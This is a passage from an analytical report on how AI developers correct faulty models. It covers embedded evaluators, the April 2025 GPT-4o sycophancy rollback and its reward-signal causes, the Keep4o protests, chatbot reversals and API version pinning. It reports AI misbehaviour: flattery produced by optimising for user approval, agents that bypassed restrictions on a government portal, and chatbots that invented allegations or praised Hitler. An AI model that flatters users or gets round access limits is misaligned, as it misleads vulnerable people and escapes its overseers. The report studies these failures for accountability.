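Apollo Research, which has published the most useful detail about its terms, will have six staff working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited the work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

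Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

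None of these evaluators can halt a training run or block a release. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thought METR was understaffed and too close to Anthropic socially to count as independent. These objections seem right about authority but too dismissive of publication. An evaluator who can report a problem, or at least report that the company has hidden the evidence, gives regulators, journalists and customers information they can act on.

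### Private control and its conflicts of interest

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is speed. An engineer who sees an alert can stop a run at once, whereas a regulator would first have to hear about it. Company staff also know how they trained the model and what their monitors can miss. Companies also have reputations to protect. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators is consistent with this, but its version gave assessors less access than Altman had promised. This suggests that concern for reputation is more likely to make a company announce a practice than carry it out as promised.

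The competitive pressure that O'Brien and colleagues saw as a reason not to withdraw a model also discourages pauses. Rivals could ease that pressure by slowing down together, but agreeing to restrict what they produce risks breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. They alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

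The suit's allegations are unproven, and a company can still decide on its own to pause training. But the suit gives lawyers a reason to advise against any joint commitment, such as a shared date for resuming training. Without such commitments, each company bears the commercial cost of its own pause.

The main objection to private control is that the people who decide whether to correct a model also gain from keeping it on sale. They also control much of the information. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Lifland expects any government power to block models to involve contested judgements, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Amodei also wants governments to have this power.

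The dangers that led to the 2026 pauses, such as escaping agents and stolen weights, threatened the companies as well as everyone else. A chatbot that pushes vouchers, like the airline's, is a harder case because its operator profits from the fault. Passengers have no vote on the board or the Trust, and the engineer on duty will get no alert because the system is working as its owner intended.

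## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and the metrics behind it

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It reversed the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by making answers look better to the people rating them without improving them.

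When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI admitted that the chatbot had done worse, including encouraging people's anger and urging them to act on impulse. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make major decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

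The two detailed accounts of what happened, from OpenAI and the New York Times, agree on the main events but differ about what the company had been warned of and how much the rollback fixed.

### OpenAI's account

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company trains such updates. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score that combines several *reward signals*, which measure, for instance, whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

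The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest answer scores higher, at 8 to 6. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still favours honesty.

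OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't blame the thumbs signal alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who talked with the model at length said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable measurements more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the update, which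 it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from early reactions that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first, and Altman promised it to paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

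The prompt edit was a temporary measure that could not have replaced the rollback. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed OpenAI's explanation and thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

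### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the newspaper's investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They learned that engineers had built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

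OpenAI's account omits the test result for the rate at which users came back each day. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but says only that users seemed to like the new model. By April, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

The accounts also differ on how specific the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. Even so, the employees' version makes the decision to release HH harder to excuse. OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy ready, since its competitor Anthropic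 had developed one in 2022.

The newspaper found that the rollback had only partly removed the fault. OpenAI restored a late-March version that employees called GG and described it as more balanced, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such gains on 27 March but do not include the company's reason for choosing GG a month later.

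In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that a shift towards training on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Their full article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a training method that used millions of users' choices between two answers each day. Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on these choices improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but people liked them far more than expected. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe.

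If the Journal is right, HH was an extreme result of a method OpenAI was already using, and restoring GG left the method's earlier effects in place. Those effects matter because many of the people who came to harm were not using HH, which was public for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them ended up in hospital, and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March and took his own life in April.

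These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT, and OpenAI disputes how much AI contributed. But the company was poorly placed to find out in early 2025, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

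OpenAI made a more thorough correction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. This time, according to the GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. That test may resemble the training too closely to be very informative. In early measurements on real conversations, which are better evidence, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

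Outside experts also found an improvement. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes a further update on 3 October, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. By the company's count, the update led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for responding to people in distress.

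Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers the same month. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the New York Times that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to the article that Low reposted, the company had declared an earlier code orange that spring over sycophancy.

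In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from increased use. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI also says that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent, and that a returning user is a sign of a useful product. People often do return because a product is useful, but the measure also counts someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot as a success. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy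 use caused those outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that judges a model by whether people return each day may fail to notice the people it is harming most.

### A model of the developer's decision

A simple model shows why a developer might make one correction and refuse another. Let:

- D be the customers and reputation that the company would lose by leaving a fault in place;
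- F be the fines and damages it could expect to pay for leaving it there;
- C be the cost of correcting it, made up of lost use, lost capabilities and engineering work;
- H be the harm that the fault would do to people outside the company, including its users.

A developer that considers only its own interests will correct the fault when D + F > C. Correcting it benefits society when D + H > C. The second sum excludes F because a fine or damages payment transfers money between parties, and counting it alongside the harm would count the same loss twice.

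Suppose a budgeting chatbot has started reassuring people who overspend. They enjoy this and use the app more, but some of them run into debt. The table uses invented numbers to show the effects over the next year of correcting the fault.

| Effect of correcting the fault ($ million) | Developer's sum | Society's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps customers who would have left | 12 | 12 |
| Avoids damage to reputation | 8 | 8 |
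| Avoids expected fines and damages | 5 | not counted |
| Prevents harm to others | not counted | 60 |
| **Total benefit** | **25** | **80** |
| Loses use of the app | 30 | 30 |
| Loses capabilities | 10 | 10 |
| Pays for engineering | 5 | 5 |
| **Total cost** | **45** | **45** |
| **Better choice** | **Leave the fault** | **Correct it** |

The developer does not correct the fault, although doing so would make society $35 million better off. It would change its decision only if the fines and damages it expects rose from $5 million to more than $25 million. The actual penalty may have to be much larger, because not everyone who is harmed will sue and win. If the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, the penalty must exceed $100 million.

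The two tests are identical when the expected penalty equals the harm. But a flat fine just large enough to work here would also force the company to correct a fault that did only $10 million of harm, even though the correction would cost society more than it saved. The company owes damages for past injuries whether or not it corrects the model now, so only the liability it can still avoid gives it a reason to act.

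The model leaves out the benefit that users get from the faulty version beyond what the company earns from them. This could matter in a case like GG, whose better maths and coding helped many people. The model also assumes that the company doesn't care about the harm itself. If the company gives other people's losses a weight *a* between 0 and 1, it will correct the fault when D + F + *a*H > C. In the example, it does so once *a* is above one third, even if the fine stays the same.

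### How well the model fits OpenAI's decisions

The model fits OpenAI's two choices in April, because a developer weighing only its own gains and losses could well have reverted HH and kept GG. Keeping HH would have hurt OpenAI, because ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it and complained at once. Replacing it was easy, since OpenAI still had a working earlier version and nobody had relied on HH for more than a few days. Going back to a version before GG would have lost a month's technical progress to fix a fault that attracted less attention.

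But an observer who can choose the numbers afterwards can make almost any decision fit, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real numbers. It is also plausible that OpenAI kept GG because, without a proper test for sycophancy, it couldn't easily tell how much worse GG was than the previous version or estimate the harm. Another case shows how much detection matters. In June, OpenAI rolled back a new snapshot of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

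Some evidence suggests that the developer is not purely self-interested. OpenAI abandoned HH within days, even though it had won on the measure the product team was following closely. In the model, the damage to OpenAI's reputation can explain this decision. GPT-5 is harder to explain, because OpenAI trained it to be less agreeable and apparently lost some engagement as a result. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* relayed a report that OpenAI had told investors that time spent in the app had fallen slightly since the company introduced content restrictions in August.

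The size of that loss is uncertain. Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* put average daily use in the United States at 28 minutes on 30 July and 20.5 minutes by late October. But July's peak came a week before GPT-5's release, and rivals launched popular products in September. ChatGPT also kept growing after the April rollback, with weekly users rising from 500 million at the end of March to about 700 million in early August, according to Turley's figures, quoted by Willison (2025). Still, Turley told staff that the safer model was failing to connect with users, so OpenAI's leaders themselves thought they had lost something by making the model safer.

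Fear of lawsuits may have been one motive for making GPT-5 safer, but Raine's parents did not sue until after its release. Some employees clearly cared about the harm itself. After Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, gave a talk in June about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues told him about relatives and friends who had had difficulties and offered to help. In the model's terms, *a* was above zero, but the October memo suggests that it wasn't high enough to be decisive, because executives began trying to regain usage within months.

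The legal risk has grown since then. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the Raines' case was going before a jury. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. If courts award large damages, F will rise for every company with a similar chatbot. Whether any law would have required OpenAI to correct GPT-4o in April 2025 is a separate question.

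A company's costs can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. In October 2025, amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, Altman announced that verified adults could soon have erotic conversations with it. By March 2026, OpenAI was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributed this to technical problems in testing and a new focus on business customers, a clearer source of revenue. These customers want software for work and have little use for a chatbot designed to keep people talking, so OpenAI had less to lose by dropping the feature.

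## Reversals forced by users, the press and politicians

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials, many under #keep4o. In one Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that complaints soon filled the thread when Altman took questions about the launch on Reddit, and that some subscribers cancelled.

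OpenAI restored GPT-4o in stages. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* reports that a first, partial restoration came within 24 hours. The following Tuesday, Altman announced that every paying customer would have GPT-4o in the model menu without changing a setting. The cheapest subscription that included it cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, and free users did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

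### From restoration to removal

Before long, users who chose GPT-4o from the menu could get answers from a different model. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Late that month, after users noticed odd replies, Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. He said that the switch applied to single messages and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active (quoted in Willison, 2025).

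Many paying customers felt cheated because they could not turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". The switching let OpenAI give these customers their model back while withholding it in the conversations where it was most dangerous.

There is decent evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than GPT-5. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers to people in serious difficulty. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

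*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested users' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The study ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on three OpenAI models and used an AI system to score every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that chance could explain. For recognising a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.41 and GPT-5-mini 9.20. The gap was much wider in a scenario about a minor who self-harms, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini scored worse on another measure because it more readily gave advice best left to professionals.

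The researchers used their own scoring tool, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the results only roughly indicate what subscribers experienced. An empathy score may also miss what people valued, such as a familiar tone. But both comparisons suggest that the users who got GPT-4o restored undid part of a safety improvement.

Altman acknowledged in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, and promised to keep it available to paying adults. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative range people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

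AI News' *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), like other outlets, applied that 0.1% share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 800,000 people, but OpenAI's figure was for daily use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. The number who used GPT-4o at least once a week must have been higher, but OpenAI did not publish it. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users could not. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

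OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was low usage. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's harmful effects hard to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Business and education customers did keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through the API.

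### What the Keep4o posts asked for

Two studies examined the movement's posts on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and agreed on a set of themes. About 27% of the posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, treating GPT-4o as a companion. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 6% of all posts did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

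Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into a protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights 27.7% of the time, compared with 14.9% for other posts. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 51.6%. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. This suggests that people demanded a say because OpenAI had taken the decision away from them, and that attachment alone doesn't explain the protest. However, complaints about choice and rights are close in meaning, so some link is unsurprising. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, whose owners were writing for an audience.

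*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and examined 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts by theme, by the reason given for keeping GPT-4o, and by claim, meaning a specific demand.

Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of the answers, and 29% users' rights. The 37% isn't comparable with Lai's 27%, which is a share of all posts. Posts citing trust or a continuing relationship made up about 15% of all the posts that Wu could interpret.

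In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users asked OpenAI to disclose, explain or take responsibility for its changes. In 42%, they asked for GPT-4o itself. Only 1% of the posts asked for compensation or another remedy for what users had lost. Restoring a model meets the demand for access, but the company can still remove the next one without explanation.

These percentages could still change. One person had recoded 200 posts to check the reasons, but Wu had not yet run the same checks on the themes or claims. Neither study represents GPT-4o's users in general, since people who were glad to see the model go had little reason to use the hashtag.

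### Exit, voice and the people who had neither

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain in the hope of changing things, which he called *voice*. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman thought voice often works better when the organisation believes the complainers might leave.

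In August 2025, subscribers could complain in Altman's Reddit thread and also cancel, and OpenAI would lose at least $20 a month for each one who did. Free users could complain just as loudly, but OpenAI would lose no subscription income if they left. OpenAI said it reversed its decision because it had heard from some of its Plus and Pro subscribers, and it restored the model for paying customers.

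Lai argues that people who saw GPT-4o as a unique companion could not take it with them to a competitor, so public pressure was their only option. Wu's data fit this, since only 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives or moving elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a few users tried to rebuild GPT-4o for themselves through the API.

The people whom GPT-4o harmed were in a much worse position. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, said many of these people were still deluded. People who believe what a chatbot has told them won't campaign to have it corrected. The families of those who died could sue, and by February 2026 a California judge had ruled that 13 suits against OpenAI should be heard together. In at least one, a ChatGPT user had killed the victim,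 who may never have used ChatGPT.

The silent group may be large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Most of them would have been using models other than GPT-4o, and the estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress. But decisions about how ChatGPT answers affect them more than anyone, and they had no campaign comparable to Keep4o.

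It would be unfair to treat the campaigners as an obstacle to safety, since some were vulnerable themselves. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that the shutdown might lead to suicides. Wu argues that users know how a model works in their own lives, which a company's tests can easily miss, and that they should be able to report this before a major change. That is a good reason to consult users, but it is less clear that their preferences should decide whether a model stays, because the people most at risk from it are missing from the discussion.

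The two outcomes also show how little control the campaigners had. Wu found that posting was heaviest around the removal in February 2026, yet OpenAI had yielded to the smaller protest in August 2025. By February, few customers still used GPT-4o, so C, the cost of the correction in the earlier model of a developer's decision, had fallen. F, the damages that OpenAI might have to pay, had probably risen with the lawsuits. Users can influence a company's decision, but the company still makes it. Public control would require some way for people to be heard whether or not they are customers, and some duty on the company to act on what they say.

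### Five other reversals

Replika's users also forced a partial reversal. Replika is an app that offers an AI friend, mentor or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. According to JD Supra, the authority was concerned about minors and emotionally vulnerable people, and the app had no age checks. Luka risked a fine of up to €20 million. In the following days, users found their chatbots no longer responded to erotic messages. Luka had done nothing to prepare them, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*.

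Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) described the effect on a man who had spent three years with a chatbot called Lily Rose and considered himself married to her. In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version of Replika, Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported. Newer users could not, and Kuyda told them the app would not support erotic content in future, according to Business Insider (2023).

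Existing customers had won an exception within about seven weeks, but the age checks that had worried the regulator took far longer. When the Italian authority eventually fined Luka €5 million, it found in technical assessments that the age-check system Luka had introduced was still deficient, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board.

The table compares this case with four others in which users, journalists or politicians objected to a model's behavior. The times are approximate.

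| Case | Trigger | Time to reversal | Who decided | What was restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic chat, 2023 | Users' distress and press coverage after Luka removed it | 7 weeks | Luka | The earlier version, for people who joined before 1 February |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Posts of historically false pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | 2 days, to a pause | Google | Images of people, six months later, for paying users first |
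| Grok's prompt incidents, May and July 2025 | Posts showing the chatbot raising "white genocide" unprompted and, later, praising Hitler | 1 day each | xAI | Normal replies, under revised instructions |
| Gemma in Google's AI Studio, 2025 | A senator's letter about an invented rape allegation | 1 day | Google | Nothing on the website; developers kept API access |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Sexualised edits of photographs of real people, including children | 3 weeks | X and xAI | Nothing; the company restricted the feature |

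A company made the decision in every case, even when a politician had asked for it. Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google on 30 October 2025 after Gemma, a model intended for developers, produced a false story that she had been accused of rape. By the next day, Google had taken the model off AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it. Blackburn could not order the removal, but a senator can call hearings and attract headlines, so a private citizen with the same complaint would probably have waited longer.

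The Gemini case shows how much faster it is to stop a feature than to repair it. Google had tuned the model to show a variety of people without allowing for requests where variety would be wrong, such as pictures of a particular historical group. It suspended all images of people within a couple of days of the inaccurate pictures spreading, and needed six months to bring them back.

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. It blamed Grok's May 2025 incident on an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company quickly corrected the prompt, began publishing Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, another change to Grok's instructions was live for 16 hours, and the chatbot praised Hitler during that time. Public pressure led xAI to remove the bad instructions both times, but its new safeguards did not prevent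 the July incident.

The image-editing case took longer, and it mostly harmed people who had not asked Grok for anything. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any photograph posted on the site, and users began using the feature to digitally undress women and children in other people's pictures. X first responded on 9 January by limiting the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot later that month could still get sexualised images from it.

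### Which faults public pressure reaches

The quickest corrections followed faults that anyone could recognise from one screenshot. No one needs statistics to see what is wrong with a picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi-era uniform, and each person who shares it adds to the company's embarrassment. These faults were also easy to stop, because Google could switch off one feature and xAI could rewrite a prompt without retraining a model or giving up much revenue.

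A fault that shows only when cases are compared causes no such embarrassment. No single score from Optum's algorithm looked wrong, and a passenger whose polite airline chatbot offered a voucher would have nothing striking to post. Sycophancy is sometimes easy to expose, because users can share a chatbot's praise for an absurd idea, as they did before the April 2025 rollback. But milder flattery can do harm over weeks of private conversation without anyone else seeing it.

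Pressure can also lead to bad corrections. When journalists and users demand an immediate response to an offensive answer, a company may impose a crude filter that blocks legitimate requests, as Google did when it temporarily suspended all images of people. In the GPT-4o case, the pressure came from people who liked the warmth and agreeableness that had made the model risky for others.

These cases can't show how often pressure works, because they were chosen from reversals that became public. Journalists rarely report a complaint that a company ignored, and a company that quietly fixes a fault may never disclose that anyone complained. The times in the table probably also make companies look faster than they are, because a company that still hasn't responded has no reversal to measure. The table could look the same if companies had acted within days on five complaints out of a hundred and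 ignored the rest. To calculate a success rate, researchers would need records of the complaints that companies rejected, which for the most part only the companies have.

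## Version pinning and retirement schedules

ChatGPT's users had to campaign to get GPT-4o back, but a business that uses a model through an API can usually stay on the version it chose. It does this by *version pinning*, or building its software on a named snapshot instead of an alias. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi et al., 2026) lists failing to pin among nine poor programming practices in software that uses language models. Fixing it can take one line of code, such as replacing the alias "gpt-4o" with the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-11-20".

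### What pinning gains and gives up

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort customers' letters. Its staff test a snapshot on 2,000 old letters, find that it sorts 97% of them correctly, and pin it. If the score on the same letters falls to 90% a month later, they can look for the cause in their own software. With an alias, they would first have to check whether the developer had switched versions. Pinning also lets them test a new version before adopting it.

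But a pinned version keeps its faults. Suppose the model misreads letters in Polish, and the developer fixes this in its next snapshot. Customers who use the alias get the fix as soon as the developer switches it. The insurer's software goes on misreading the letters until someone tests the new snapshot and moves to it, or until the developer retires the old one. The developer could put a new filter around the old snapshot, but that wouldn't correct how the model reads Polish. The insurer may not know about the fault, and the people who wrote the letters can't tell which version read them.

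Pinning gives customers some of the developer's control over when a correction arrives. The developer can withdraw a faulty snapshot in an emergency, but otherwise it must retire the snapshot to move every customer off it.

Customers can also pin only the versions a developer offers. In March 2025, OpenAI gave API customers the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said it planned to put the same improvements into a dated snapshot. Wu found that this snapshot never appeared. OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026, after what VentureBeat reported was about three months' notice, and the newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI could pin any of the later versions, including the late-March one that the company restored after the sycophancy rollback. Researchers now can't run that version through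 OpenAI's API to measure how sycophantic it was.

### Notice rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Each company decides how much warning its API customers get before it retires a model. The table gives the current rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google has separate rules for its Gemini API and for Google Cloud, its business platform.

| Provider | Type of model | Minimum notice |
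|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image generators | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |
| Google, Gemini API | Previews | 2 weeks |
| Google Cloud | Stable | No set number of days; Google announces the date once the next stable version is out |

Anthropic promises less notice than OpenAI, but for each active model it also publishes a tentative date, usually a year after release, before which it doesn't expect to retire the model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. The notice Anthropic gives is now close to its promised minimum. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days.

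Google's retirement dates move more. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed only the "earliest" month in which each model might close. In September 2026, the company postponed one image model's retirement from October to the following March, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Extensions help customers who are running late, but some customers reported losing access early. In July 2026, several wrote in a thread on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, that the model had stopped responding three months before its listed date. The cause isn't known.

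Advance notice of a model's retirement helps customers only if they have a suitable replacement. In August 2026 the operator of a family wellness app asked Google for help in a post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*. The app had to process its data in Canada, and the recommended replacements didn't appear to allow this. Google's email and its documentation gave October dates four days apart. Google Cloud did not offer a newer model with processing in Canada until 9 November. The old model was due to enter a period of extended access in October, so the app may have kept working throughout, but in August its operator had no way to plan the move.

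### What customers did when models retired

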